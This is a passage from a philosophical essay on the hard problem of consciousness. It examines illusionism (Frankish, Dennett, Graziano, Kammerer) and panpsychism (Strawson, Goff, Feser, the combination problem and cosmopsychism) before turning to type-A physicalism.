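Type-B physicalists think the mistake is to infer two properties from two concepts. They agree that the concept of an experience is independent of the concept of a brain process, but deny that the experience and the brain process must therefore be distinct properties. The concepts of a table and a packing case also differ, but a table can be a packing case.

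On this view, Chalmers's question makes sense. Someone who knows about electric discharges, but does not know that lightning is an electric discharge, can reasonably ask why lightning appears whenever a cloud discharges. The answer is that the lightning is the discharge. The person understood the word "lightning" but lacked a piece of information. Ryle's visitor to Oxford, by contrast, misunderstood the word "university", and understanding it better would have been enough to correct him.

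A type-B physicalist therefore cannot say that asking why a brain process comes with pain is like asking how DNA is a gene. We can see that the second question is confused by reflecting on the concept of a gene, but we need evidence, not just reflection on the concept of pain, to show that pain is C-fibre firing. Papineau thinks that people may keep asking why the brain process comes with pain even when they have that evidence. He suspects that dualism appeals to us because of the way our minds work, and that materialists will still feel its appeal after accepting that dualism is false.

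## Illusionists, who say experience is not what it seems

Papineau expects even convinced materialists to keep feeling that pain must be something more than the firing of C-fibres. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish, who coined the term "illusionism", wants to explain that feeling while denying that pain is anything more. He holds that experience as philosophers describe it does not exist, and that researchers should find out why it seems to.

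### What Frankish denies and what he keeps

Suppose someone appears to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that the power is real and revise physics to account for it, accept it and explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or conclude that nobody has such a power and try to find out how the trick works. Frankish thinks theorists of consciousness face the same choice. Chalmers adds new basic laws to nature, type-B physicalists try to explain consciousness with existing science, and illusionists try to explain why experience seems to be something it is not.

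Illusionists deny that anything has phenomenal properties, the inner qualities usually thought to make up what it is like to see red or have a toothache. Philosophers often describe these qualities as simple, private, impossible to put into words and directly known to the person who has them. Frankish accepts that people see red and have toothaches. He uses "experience" for whatever states our senses directly produce, so he can say that a toothache is a real experience, which the person recognises and wants to be rid of. In his view, the person is mistaken only in thinking that the state has a simple inner quality.

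Frankish expects people to go on talking about how things feel. Someone who says after seeing *King Lear* that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking is talking about a fiction, not the actor's gestures. She is not mistaken, even though there was no anguish on the stage. Frankish thinks that everyday talk about the quality of experience also describes a fiction, though most people don't realise it.

Many physicalists partly agree with Frankish. They say that the hurting of a toothache is real and physical, and that introspection misleads us only by presenting it as private or indescribable. Frankish calls this view weak illusionism and his own strong illusionism. He defines a quasi-phenomenal property as a physical property that has nothing felt about it but that introspection typically represents as phenomenal. Strong illusionists think we introspect only properties of this kind. Weak illusionists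 have to say that there is also something felt, but Frankish doubts that anything felt is left once they deny that it is private, indescribable and the like. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, François Kammerer (2024) notes that some physicalists concede so much to illusionism that the difference between the two views becomes merely verbal.

Frankish uses a similar argument against the phenomenal concept strategy. If our concept of pain were only the concept of *something* going on in us, as Smart's topic-neutral descriptions suggest, nobody would find it hard to believe that it is physical. If the concept presents a feel, physicalists must either explain how a feel can be physical or admit that the concept misrepresents a brain state. Balog would answer that a concept that contains the pain itself is bound to seem cut off from neuroscience. But in *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to her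 and other commentators, Frankish (2016) points out that we might have a concept of this kind for a belief and would have no trouble accepting that the belief is physical. This is a good objection to Balog's explanation of the gap. It does not refute type-B physicalists who, like Papineau, think that identities need no explaining. Frankish says only that others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

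Frankish's positive argument starts from the observation that phenomenal properties resist physical explanation and that people can detect them only in their own case. Elsewhere we would take this as a sign of illusion. We can think about such properties only if our minds represent them, and introspection gives us no way to check those representations. Frankish concludes that if there is even a small chance that we are wrong about phenomenal properties, we probably are. To suggest that illusion is the simpler explanation, he borrows the magician James Randi's remark that if Uri Geller performed his feats by divine means, he was "doing it the hard way".

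The argument depends on that small chance. Searle, Strawson and Chalmers deny that there is one.

### How introspection could mislead

Illusionism replaces the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain how the impression of phenomenal properties arises and why it is so powerful. The explanation must not assume that the impression itself has a felt quality, since that would bring back the phenomenal properties that illusionism denies.

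Frankish's main predecessor is Daniel Dennett, who in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) compared consciousness to the display on a computer screen. The icons and folders correspond only loosely to anything inside the machine, but people can use them to control it without knowing how it works. Dennett suggested that introspection gives us a similarly simplified version of events in the brain, which helps us manage ourselves. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody sits inside the head watching a screen. On his account, the illusion arises because the brain's many unconscious systems have only limited access to one another, and it appears in what the whole person judges and says.

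Dennett also tried to show that the idea of a phenomenal property is confused. In a case from his *Sweet Dreams* (2005), which Frankish retells, people fail to notice repeated colour changes in an image when a brief masking stimulus separates each presentation from the next. The visual system must register the changes at some level. Dennett asks believers in phenomenal properties to imagine this happening to them and say whether their phenomenal colours were changing before they noticed. They have three possible answers.

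- If the colours were changing, phenomenal properties can change without our noticing, and for all we know they do so all the time.
- If the colours changed only when the viewer noticed, phenomenal properties look like products of our own judgements.
- If the viewer doesn't know, it is unclear what could settle the matter.

The case counts strongly against the idea that we know our own experience completely, but less strongly against the existence of experience. Someone who believes in experience can give the first answer and say that people often miss details of their experience, as they miss details of a room. Toothaches are also a harder case for Dennett, because it is much less plausible that someone could fail to notice a severe pain come and go.

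Other illusionists have tried to say what introspection gets wrong. A sensory state has complex chemical and biological properties, carries information about its object and sets off thoughts and emotions. According to Frankish, introspection lets us recognise such a state but registers little of this detail, and represents it all as one simple feel. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares the result to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks exactly like the triangle from one angle. Humphrey suggests that some brain states are like Gregory's object, and look remarkable only from the point of view of introspection.

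The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes a more definite mechanism, in which the brain controls its own attention with the help of a simplified model, the attention schema. The model leaves out the neurons and represents attending to an apple as a kind of mental possession of it. A robot with such a model would report that its possession of the apple was an essence inside the robot, with no physically describable properties. Graziano prefers to call the model a caricature rather than an illusion, because attention is real and the model is useful. Frankish accepts the point and describes phenomenal consciousness as "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature".

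Graziano's theory plausibly explains why a machine might insist that its awareness was not physical. It does less to explain why pain seems so unlike the smell of coffee. The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes the related objection that beliefs are too coarse to account for the detail of experience. Frankish suggests that we might get this detail from our sensory states, by representing a quality as the one that goes with this particular sensory content. He admits that such proposals are "hand-waving" until someone works them out.

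In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. He accepts that it is an illusion but rejects physicalism. People arrived at the physical picture of the world by relying on experience, so he thinks physicalists who call experience an illusion undermine their own evidence. Frankish replies that only the apparent feel of experience is illusory. Someone who judges that there is a red postbox in front of her can be right about the postbox while being wrong about a reddish quality in her mind. This answer seems sufficient, because evolution and scientific method can make our judgements about postboxes reliable whether or not we understand our own sensory states.

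### Is the appearance the reality?

A straight stick can look bent in water, but it is hard to see how a toothache could merely seem to hurt. Searle made this objection when he said that with consciousness the existence of the appearance is the reality, a remark Pigliucci endorses. Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, quotes some of the stronger reactions to illusionism. Searle wrote that "surely no sane person could deny the existence of feelings", and Galen Strawson called the denial "crazy, in a distinctively philosophical way".

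Chalmers's version of the objection is that experience is part of the evidence a theory has to explain. Physicists posited electrons to explain other things and could in principle give them up for a better theory, but he does not think anyone posited experience in this way. In his view, a theory that accounts for everything people say about experience but denies that they have it leaves out some of the evidence.

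Frankish replies to Searle that "seem" can mean two things. When it seems to someone that she is having an experience with a greenish feel, this could mean that she is introspecting something with that feel, in which case she does have such an experience. Illusionists mean that she represents herself as having one, and is therefore disposed to judge and say that she does. She can represent a greenish feel without having it, just as people can represent ghosts that don't exist. The representation itself doesn't need a greenish feel either; a guidebook can describe a green meadow in black ink. Frankish thinks the representation's causes and its role in her thinking determine what it represents.

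Another version of the objection is that reports of experience are already as cautious as they can be. A witness can weaken "There is a green patch" to "There seems to be a green patch", but "There seems to seem to be a green patch" is no more cautious than that. Frankish agrees that we don't correct people's sincere reports of how things seem to them. Following Dennett, he suggests that people may have the same authority over how things seem to them as a novelist has over her characters, whom nobody can correct her about because she makes them up.

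Illusionism is not self-contradictory if "seeming" is read as representing. But this reading does not show that a toothache involves nothing more than representing, and anyone who has had one will suspect that it involves more. Frankish rightly says that this is the point at issue, so Searle's opponents need a theory of these representations before they can claim to have explained the seeming.

Balog asks illusionists how we came to have concepts of phenomenal properties if nothing has such properties. She argues that these concepts would be either always misapplied or meaningless "mental junk". Frankish compares them to a spectator's thought at a séance, "that kind of ectoplasm". The spectator recognises something real, perhaps a piece of cloth, but combines this with a false theory about what it is. We may recognise a type of brain state and combine this with a theory that it has a simple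 inner quality. This would explain how the concept can be meaningful even though nothing fits it. Balog thinks our concept of pain is too simple and direct to have such parts, but Frankish expects research to reveal them. He points to people with pain asymbolia, who recognise pains but no longer find them distressing, and asks whether their concept of pain contains less than ours.

Frankish also replies to Chalmers that people's reports about their experience are data, but so are the reports of people who believe in a god. In a story of Dennett's, anthropologists visit a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. They record everything the believers say about him and remain neutral about what lies behind the myth. To claim that experience itself is a datum beyond doubt, Chalmers has to say that we are directly acquainted with it, so that simply having an experience makes us aware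 of it. Frankish objects that we still have to represent an experience before we can think about it, remember it or mention it. Those representations can be wrong, so our thoughts about experience would still not be certain.

This is a strong argument against certainty, but Goff points out that data need not be certain. Frankish agrees, and adds that uncertain data can be rejected in favor of a good theory. Chalmers also argues, without relying on infallibility, that illusionism must be false because it is so obvious that we have experiences. Kammerer replied in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of this argument cannot give its main premise the kind of support it needs. Even so, illusionists have to persuade people that a chain of theoretical considerations is more credible than the belief that toothaches hurt, which is difficult while the illusion problem remains unsolved.

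Pereboom has tried to find an everyday case in which introspection misleads someone. Members of a college fraternity show a new recruit a razor, blindfold him, tell him they are about to cut his throat, and then touch it with an icicle. For a moment he thinks he feels pain, though he actually feels cold. Kammerer objects that introspection may have presented the sensation correctly and the recruit misjudged it, just as someone who expects a yellow table can judge that a white table is yellow even though it looks white to him. And if we suppose that everything really did appear to the recruit exactly as if he were in pain, we are strongly inclined to say that he was in pain.

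### Kammerer's difficulty

Kammerer is himself an illusionist, so he concludes that illusionists have overlooked part of their task, not that the recruit's appearances were infallible. They have to explain why it is so hard even to conceive that we lack phenomenal properties, as well as why we think we have them.

He compares two of his own beliefs. It seems to him that he has two hands, and he would need a great deal of evidence to give up this belief. But he can easily understand how it could be false, since he might be an armless man dreaming. It also seems to him that he is having a visual experience of a friend's red dress. When he tries to suppose that this is false, he imagines that he only seems to be having the experience, but that seeming already appears to be enough for having it. The supposition therefore looks incoherent, which does not happen with any other illusion.

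Graziano says people resist illusionism because they believe so strongly in conscious experience. People once found it hard to accept Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours, because the visual system represents white as simple. Kammerer answers that they could at least understand the suggestion that white light is not as it looks. People believe even more strongly that they have hands, yet they can understand the suggestion that they don't.

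Pereboom points to the lack of an independent check on introspection. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, two equal lines look unequal, but anyone can measure them with a ruler. Kammerer imagines that physicists have used all the gold on Earth to build the only possible detector of a new particle. They have no independent check on the detector either, but they could easily suppose that it was faulty. Levine suggested to him that this is because we know how detectors in general can go wrong. So Kammerer imagines a second device, left behind by aliens, whose workings nobody understands and which may detect something nonphysical. Its users could still wonder whether it was broken.

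Kammerer's own solution, as Frankish summarises it, is that we are born with a rough theory of perception and apply it when we introspect. When we apply the theory to pain, it leads to a contradiction.

1. To have an illusion of something is to be mentally affected exactly as if one were correctly perceiving it, although it is absent.
2. Anyone who correctly perceives a pain of her own has that pain.
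3. So to be affected exactly as if one were correctly perceiving a pain is to have the pain.
4. So in an illusion of pain, the pain would be both present and absent.

The contradiction follows only if we accept the inborn account of illusion in line 1. An illusionist can instead define an illusion technically, as a false representation that the mind produces systematically and that persists after one learns the truth. On this definition, an illusion of pain is possible, though we still cannot imagine it from the inside.

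This is a better explanation than Graziano's or Pereboom's because it predicts that illusionism will strike people as incoherent as well as unlikely. But it is a guess about innate psychology and needs independent evidence. A realist could accept it and say that the innate theory happens to be true of pain. Frankish concedes that explaining the resistance to illusionism would not show that illusionism is true.

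### A false presupposition or a senseless question?

Pigliucci accepts that experience is as it seems and says that Chalmers's question confuses explaining an experience with having one. Frankish thinks the question makes sense. If brain states had phenomenal properties, it would be reasonable to ask why, and he agrees with Chalmers that such properties would be very hard to explain physically. But he thinks brain states have no such properties, so he rejects the question as having a false presupposition, like the question of why the king of France is bald.

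This difference affects what Pigliucci and Frankish each have to prove. If Chalmers's question made no sense, analyzing its wording might be enough to dismiss it. Showing that it rests on a false presupposition usually takes evidence, which here would be a working theory of how introspection misrepresents the brain. Frankish also replaces the hard problem with the question of why we seem to have phenomenal properties. Pigliucci cannot simply adopt this question, because he agrees with Searle that to seem to have an experience is to have one.

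Some critics suspect that illusionists avoid the hard problem by changing what they mean by "consciousness". Frankish holds that consciousness is real but not what it seems, according to Closer To Truth's online summary, *Frankish’s Illusionism*. Graziano has written that "consciousness doesn't happen" but has also objected to being told that he denies its existence. In IAI's online article *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness*, a critic accuses Graziano of what Strawson calls "looking-glassing", or shifting the word's meaning to suit the occasion.

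Eric Schwitzgebel offered a definition that might prevent such shifts. He lists clear examples of conscious states and of states that are not conscious, and defines consciousness as the most obvious feature that all the conscious states have and the others lack. Frankish accepts that consciousness in this sense exists, and says that the feature may turn out to be a set of representations that create the illusion of phenomenal properties. Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, argues that illusionists should not settle for this, because definitions of this kind look innocent but yield a concept that already contains the problematic assumptions. He thinks illusionists should say openly that nothing fits that concept. His advice makes illusionism harder to believe but easier to distinguish from ordinary physicalism, and it is the better answer to the charge of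 looking-glassing.

The philosopher Pete Mandik, in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), comes closest to a charge of senselessness with a view he calls qualia quietism. Terms such as "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" are defined only through one another, and Mandik thinks they have no clear content. If so, denying that phenomenal properties exist is as pointless as asserting it. He also doubts that there is a widespread illusion, since most people outside philosophy departments find their experiences ordinary. Frankish compares quietism to a comedy sketch in which a psychiatrist's only advice to a patient is "Stop it!" He answers that people learn the concept of a phenomenal property from examples and puzzles, such as where the colour of an after-image is located, and that children think of some of these puzzles for themselves. He suspects that the resulting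 concept is not fully coherent, which brings him a little nearer to Ryle, but he thinks it has enough content to say that nothing fits it.

In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (*Scientific American*, September), the philosopher Tim Bayne (2026) raises a different worry about the word. He asks whether "consciousness" belongs in science at all, because it may group together things that have no common nature, or separate things that do. Like Hacker, he notes that ancient Greek had no word for it, but he adds that this doesn't settle the question. The concept could be a poor tool for research even if no one is under an illusion. If scientists did divide the concept, Chalmers could still ask his question about each of Bayne's own examples, such as tasting a ripe strawberry or feeling sand between one's toes.

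## Panpsychists, who place experience in matter itself

Panpsychists keep the usual idea of experience and give up the usual idea of matter, whereas illusionists do the reverse. They hold that basic physical things, such as electrons and quarks, have experience in some very simple form, and that the experience of people and animals somehow comes from it. They don't have to say that socks or tables feel anything, since a collection of things with experience need not have any experience of its own. They think a brain feeling pain seems mysterious only because people assume that matter in itself has no feeling, which no physicist has shown to be true.

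### What matter does and what it is

The main argument comes from two British writers of the 1920s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (not a panpsychist himself) and the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, quotes both at length. Russell said that physics is mathematical "not because we know so much about the physical world" but because we know so little, and can discover only its mathematical properties. Eddington made the same point about laboratory instruments. Physicists learn about an atom by reading pointers on dials, but they can't learn from the readings what the atom is in itself.

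In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* (2024), Goff says that physicists can tell us what mass does but not what it is. In his conversation with Sobrado, he compares this to playing chess without caring what the pieces are made of. Chalmers's structure-and-dynamics argument begins from much the same observation, but Russell and Eddington used it to ask what matter might be in itself.

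Eddington thought there was one exception to our ignorance. Each of us knows a single piece of matter, our own brain, by having the experiences that go on in it. He took this as the only hint anyone has about what lies behind the pointer readings. He called it "rather silly" to suppose that what lies behind them is inconsistent with thought, "and then to wonder where the thought comes from".

1. Physics describes what matter does and not what it is in itself.
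2. Matter has some inner nature, which does the things that physics describes.
3. The only inner nature we know is experience, which we know from our own case.
4. So the best guess is that the inner nature of all matter is experience of some kind.

Some philosophers reject line 2. They think that mass is nothing beyond what it does, so physics leaves nothing out. Russell and others replied that, on this view, each property is defined only by other properties, which are defined the same way, so nothing ever gets a nature. Goff finds the reply attractive but does not rely on it. He says that even if a world where things have no nature beyond what they do is possible, so is a world with inner natures, and we should choose between them by asking which better helps us explain consciousness.

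Panpsychism would help explain how pain can affect behavior. On Chalmers's naturalistic dualism, pain seems to have no effect on what people do. If pain is instead what certain neural firing is in itself, then pain makes people wince, and no cause besides the firing is needed. Papineau's identification of pain with a brain process gives the same result, but he expects science to describe that process fully in scientific terms, whereas a panpsychist thinks a scientific description leaves out what the process is in itself.

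### Chalmers on information

Chalmers had sketched a view of this kind in 1995, as part of his third and most speculative principle. He used "information" in roughly the sense of the mathematician Claude Shannon. An information space is a set of possible states with differences between them, and a physical system embodies the space if the differences between the system's states can have further effects. Chalmers proposed that when an experience and the processing behind it share a structure, as they do with colour, the same information has two aspects, one physical and one experienced.

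If all information has both a physical and an experiential aspect, experience is nearly everywhere. A mouse processes information in simpler ways than a person does and would have simpler experience. A thermostat might have the simplest experience. Chalmers left open whether some further condition limits which information has an experiential aspect, but he thought it would be surprising for a basic property to appear only occasionally, since most are spread more evenly.

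Chalmers then added Russell's point that physicists describe each thing by its relations to other things, and those by their relations to others. Unless something has a nature of its own, the world is "pure causal flux", with nothing for causes to connect. Chalmers suggested that these natures might be experiences, which would give experience "a subtle kind of causal relevance". He advised anyone working on a scientific theory to ignore this speculation.

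Chalmers has since taken panpsychism more seriously. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, he calls it "exciting and promising" because it might keep the advantages of both materialism and dualism. He also considers panprotopsychism, a closely related view on which basic things have no experience but have special properties that together make up experience. These properties would have to be more than structure, and anyone who fully understood them could work out the facts about experience from them. Nobody can say what they are like, so the view is hard to refute and to use.

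### Strawson against emergence

Most physicalists think experience emerges from matter that has none, as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not liquid. Galen Strawson thinks this is impossible. He calls himself a physicalist because he believes everything real is physical, but he denies physics can describe everything about the physical. He writes that people who find it hard to see how experience could be physical "have already made a large and fatal mistake", which is to think they know enough about matter to see a conflict.

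Strawson compares physicalists who contrast the mental with the physical to people who talk about cows and animals as if these were opposed categories. Ryle's view is very close to this, since he would have found "There are cows and animals in the field" absurd for the same reason as "There are physical processes and mental processes". But Ryle thought philosophers had misunderstood the mind, whereas Strawson thinks they are right about experience and have misunderstood matter. In his version of the charge, Strawson accepts Chalmers's description of experience and objects to the other half of the question, which treats brain processes as something that might have gone on without any feeling.

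Strawson is right that physics has not shown that matter lacks experience, so the usual assumption that it does is unsupported. But the assumption could still be true. To show that it is false, he needs his argument about emergence, which is roughly as follows.

1. Experience is real, and everything real is physical.
2. Everything physical consists of basic entities of the kinds that our universe contains.
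3. So in a living brain, basic entities make up experience with nothing added.
4. If one thing emerges from another, something in the nature of the second must account for it.
5. Nothing in the nature of wholly non-experiential entities could account for experience.
6. So at least some basic entities have experience.

The conclusion covers only some basic entities. Strawson extends it to all of them because he would "bet a lot" against such a deep division among them.

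Line 5 is the controversial one. Strawson supports it by explaining why liquidity isn't puzzling. Water molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice, and a large number of molecules doing this just is a liquid. The explanation involves only shapes, forces and motions. He says that getting a feeling from these would be more like building an object that takes up space out of points that take up none.

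An obvious reply is that biologists once felt the same way about life. Nineteenth-century vitalists thought that living things could not come from lifeless matter, and they were wrong. Strawson answers by imagining a machine that copies a child atom by atom. He argues that we could explain in detail how the copy grows, breathes and digests using only physics, chemistry and biology, but could not explain its experience this way at all. He thinks the problem of life went away because life, apart from experience, consists of such processes.

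That is a good answer to the comparison with vitalism, but it does not establish line 5. Strawson says his claim is about what depends on what, not about what people can understand. Yet his evidence is that people can't see how non-experiential matter could produce feeling, and at one point he calls this an "unargued intuition". His remarks about ignorance also count against him, because if we know almost nothing about the inner nature of matter, we are in a poor position to say that no non-experiential nature could produce feeling. His argument does not rule out Stoljar's hope for a future account in terms of unknown physical properties.

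Line 1 rules out Chalmers's dualism by assumption. A dualist can say that a basic law connects brain processes with experience, and that nothing in the nature of neurons explains the law. Strawson says that emergence without a reason would be a miracle every time it happened. But a miracle is usually an exception to a regularity, and this law would have no exceptions. Strawson also allows that the basic entities may have their own fundamental properties for no reason.

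### Galileo's error

In *Galileo's Error* (2019), Philip Goff traces the mistake about matter to Galileo. He argues that Galileo created the problem of consciousness when he set out to describe nature entirely in mathematics. Sizes, shapes and motions are easy to measure, but the look of red and the smell of coffee are not, so Galileo held that these qualities exist only in the mind of whoever perceives them. Later scientists inherited a picture of matter that left these qualities out. Goff emphasises that leaving them out was a philosophical decision that no experiment required.

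If Goff is right, the success of physical science gives no reason to expect that it will one day explain experience, because it succeeded by setting the qualities aside. He told Sobrado that expecting otherwise is a bit like concluding that telescopes would help with pure mathematics because they are so good for looking at the stars. Rovelli also said that people made the gap between mind and world themselves, but he inferred that they can simply stop making it. Goff thinks they must put the qualities back into matter, and he offers panpsychism as a way to do that.

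Edward Feser, an American philosopher who follows Aristotle, accepts the panpsychists' history of the problem but rejects their solution. In *The problem with the "hard problem"*, Feser (2024) blames the modern concept of matter for the difficulty. In *Problems for Goff's panpsychism*, Feser (2022) argues that Galileo's picture of matter leads to dualism. If red as we see it is not in matter, it is not in the brain, since the brain is matter. So if it exists in the mind, the mind cannot be the brain. The seventeenth-century philosophers Cudworth and Malebranche had already seen this. Feser concludes that anyone who accepts Galileo's account of matter and then looks for a materialist account of the mind is attempting the impossible.

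Feser leaves the redness in the apple, where common sense puts it. Goff takes the quality that Galileo removed from the apple and places it in the brain, with something like it in every electron. Feser compares this to making up for a theft by giving the stolen money to everyone except the victim. He also thinks Goff generalises hastily from brains to electrons, since brains are a minute part of the matter in the universe and the most complex things in it. This is a serious objection to the step from line 3 to line 4 in the argument from inner natures. Goff can answer that a world with one kind of inner nature is simpler than a world with two. But simplicity seems a weak reason for attributing feelings to electrons.

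Feser also denies that only experience could fill out the structure that physics describes, and says that ordinary objects fill it out. He compares physics to a pen-and-ink portrait, which leaves out most of a face, though nobody finds it mysterious what the rest of the face consists of.

On his website, Feser (2022) also expressed sympathy with the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that the hard problem is a pseudo-problem, saying that it arises only for those who follow Galileo. That claim is too strong. If redness really is in the apple, the apple is red even in a dark cupboard with nobody looking. When someone opens the door, light reaches her eyes and signals travel to her brain, and Chalmers can still ask why she is now aware of the red. It is even harder to treat the pain of a toothache as a property of the outside world.

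Feser regards awareness as a property of the whole animal that does not reduce to the properties of its parts. He denies it to plants and electrons because they have no appetites and do not move about in search of anything. This view is part of hylomorphism, Aristotle's doctrine that a living thing is matter with a certain form. In *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness* (2020), William Jaworski likewise argues that the hard problem arises only if hylomorphism is false, because a hylomorphist takes structure to be a basic principle of explanation. That may be right, but Feser then has to accept that physics cannot explain the awareness of animals, as Chalmers also holds.

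### Why should many small subjects make a large one?

Suppose Anna has a toothache and every particle in her brain has a tiny experience of its own. Her head then contains a vast number of tiny subjects, none of which feels the pain. It is not clear why there should also be Anna, who does feel it.

Philosophers call this the combination problem. William James posed it in the nineteenth century by imagining twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men stand in a row or are jammed together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. James said that a hundred feelings packed together would likewise remain a hundred feelings. If a hundred-and-first appeared, belonging to the group, it would be "a totally new fact". Chalmers turns this into an argument, which for Anna would go like this.

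1. If the particles' experiences make up Anna's experience, then the particles could not have had those experiences without there being a further subject, Anna.
2. However many subjects there are, they could always have existed, with their experiences, without any further subject.
3. So the particles' experiences do not make up Anna's.

The case for line 2 is that we can conceive of all the tiny subjects existing without Anna. Many panpsychists rejected physicalism by the same kind of reasoning, from what we can conceive to what is possible, and Chalmers remarks that they are not well placed to object to it now.

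Panpsychists who could explain where Anna comes from would still have to explain the qualities and structure of her experience. Physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties, so there should be only a handful of basic qualities, and it is hard to see how these could yield every colour, smell and pain. If experience is the inner nature of what physics describes, Anna's experience should also have the structure of her brain, with its billions of separate cells, but she sees a smooth patch of red. Chalmers considers this mismatch one of the more powerful arguments against the view.

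Goff thinks the gap between particles and people is at least narrower than the one physicalists face, because the same kinds of concept apply on both sides. That is true, but when James's twelve men each think of one word, their thoughts still don't combine into someone's thought of the whole sentence.

Several replies try to supply what is missing. One posits a law of nature by which a new subject appears whenever particles form a suitable system. Under such a law Anna would exist, but the problem of mental causation would return. If the particles already account for everything her body does, there is nothing left for her own pain to cause. Panpsychism would then lose the advantage over dualism that made it attractive.

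William Seager, who named the combination problem, suggests that small subjects merge into a large one and cease to exist separately. Quantum entanglement is a possible model, since two particles can form a single system that physicists treat as more basic than either. Chalmers doubts that brains contain entanglement stable enough for this. The structure of an entangled system also seems no closer to that of human experience than the structure of an unentangled one.

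Goff once proposed that a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", ties small subjects together into a large one. The natural candidate is the relation between two experiences that someone has together, like the sight and the sound of a passing train. But it is hard to make this relation tie together the right things. If bonding passes from one particle to the next, it will probably link everything in the universe into one giant subject. Otherwise, there will be countless small overlapping subjects, none of which is Anna. Chalmers still rates this among the more promising approaches.

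Another response is to do without tiny subjects, which removes the need to explain how they add up. Sam Coleman, in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, describes a view called panqualityism, on which the world consists of qualities like those we experience, "only without anyone experiencing them". Coleman then has to explain how awareness of these qualities arises, which he does in terms of its function. Chalmers objects that anyone who thinks a function cannot amount to an experience should say the same about awareness. Panqualityism therefore seems to face the original hard problem again.

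In *Building minds*, Lewtas (2017) looks to split-brain patients for evidence that minds can combine. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains, and in certain tests some of them behave as if each half had a mind of its own. This suggests that two minds might be joined in an undivided brain. Such cases could make it more credible that minds combine, but they could not explain why, and they involve halves of brains, which are far larger and more complex than electrons.

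### The universe as the subject

Some panpsychists, called cosmopsychists, hold that the universe as a whole is the basic subject and that everything else, particles included, depends on it. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who argues that parts depend on wholes and ultimately on the whole universe. Their view also fits a physics in which the basic things are fields extending everywhere and a particle is a local disturbance in a field. Cosmopsychists avoid having to explain how small subjects add up, but they have to explain how one enormous subject comes to contain Anna and everybody else, which looks just as difficult.

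Goff now prefers a view of this kind. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), he argued that panpsychism cannot explain the sort of consciousness that people ordinarily take themselves to have. Ten years later, he defended panpsychism in *Galileo's Error*, while granting that nobody had solved the combination problem. In his 2024 paper, he rejects the particle-based version and proposes "hybrid cosmopsychism".

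On this proposal, the universe has an immensely detailed experience whose structure is the one physicists describe. Basic laws turn certain parts of the universe, such as working brains, into subjects in their own right. A new subject takes all its experiences from the universe and gives them back when it dies. Goff illustrates the transfer with a witch who gets headaches and passes each one to a passer-by, who then feels that very pain rather than a similar one.

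Anna does not feel what every electron in her head is doing, so the laws must also limit which experiences she inherits. Goff imagines someone who sees a lake with trees around it and birds overhead, and a second person who inherits only the experience of the lake. Similarly, Anna would inherit only the large-scale patterns in her part of the universe's experience, which would address the mismatch between the brain's structure and hers. Goff tries out integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's information belongs to it as a whole, to determine which parts of the universe become subjects. A brain region would be a subject if it had more integrated information than any of its parts and any larger thing containing it. A cup of coffee would not be a subject if its molecules had more integrated information than the cup.

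The proposal is ingenious, and it answers the argument about causes better than most. The qualities that Anna inherits were already causing events in her brain and still do, so physicists should not expect to see any change when she becomes a subject. But this means her body would behave in exactly the same way, and she would still say "I have a toothache", if she had never become a subject and the pain had stayed with the universe. The pain helps cause her words, but the fact that it is *hers* does not, which is nearly as odd as the consequence that troubled Chalmers in his own view.

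Much of Goff's explanation also depends on his laws. A conscious universe and laws that turn some of its parts into conscious subjects together guarantee that such subjects exist. But a dualist can say just as truly that brains and laws connecting them to experience together guarantee experience. Goff can claim a more uniform world than the dualist's, with one kind of property instead of two.

### Has the problem only moved?

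Sobrado suggested to Goff that panpsychism merely turns the hard problem upside down, since panpsychists must explain how matter comes from consciousness. Goff agreed but said the inverted problem is much easier. He argued that physics describes only mathematical structure, so panpsychists need only a set of simple conscious beings that interact in the right patterns, and those patterns are the physical world. He no longer uses the phrase "hard problem" because many people take it to presuppose that the physical comes first.

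This answer is fair as far as structure goes, but it may be incomplete. In *Missing Entities*, Aleksiev argues that a popular form of panpsychism leaves a gap between basic experiences and some physical things, including spacetime. Entities that interact must presumably stand in some relation to one another, and it is not obvious how a collection of experiences could provide the space between them.

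Another form of the objection is that panpsychists say experience was there from the start but never explain why it exists. Chalmers had replied to this in 1995. He argued that nothing in physics explains why matter exists either, and that nobody holds this against theories of matter, because they explain so much else.

The reply is reasonable, but it sets a standard that panpsychism has not yet met. A panpsychist who takes the experience of electrons as basic should be able to work out from it why Anna's tooth hurts. Without a solution to the combination problem, the panpsychist can only add a law under which such experience gives rise to her pain.

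## Whether asking "why is it experienced?" is a conceptual mistake

Unlike Chalmers and panpsychists, type-A physicalists think nothing is left to explain once we have fully explained what the brain does. In their view, someone who still asks why it is experienced is making the same mistake that Chalmers finds in someone who asks how DNA is a gene after learning what DNA does. They usually argue for this by comparing experience with life, heat or light, where almost everyone would now find the same question silly.

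### Life

Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, replied to Chalmers's article with a story about a vitalist. The vitalist tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life. They may take another century to solve, but he considers them far easier than the hard problem, which is life itself. He says he can imagine something that did all these things and wasn't alive, and he complains of a bait-and-switch. Dennett's only reply is that the vitalist hasn't imagined what he says he has. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is making a conceptual mistake, and Dennett asks him to show that his question about consciousness is different.

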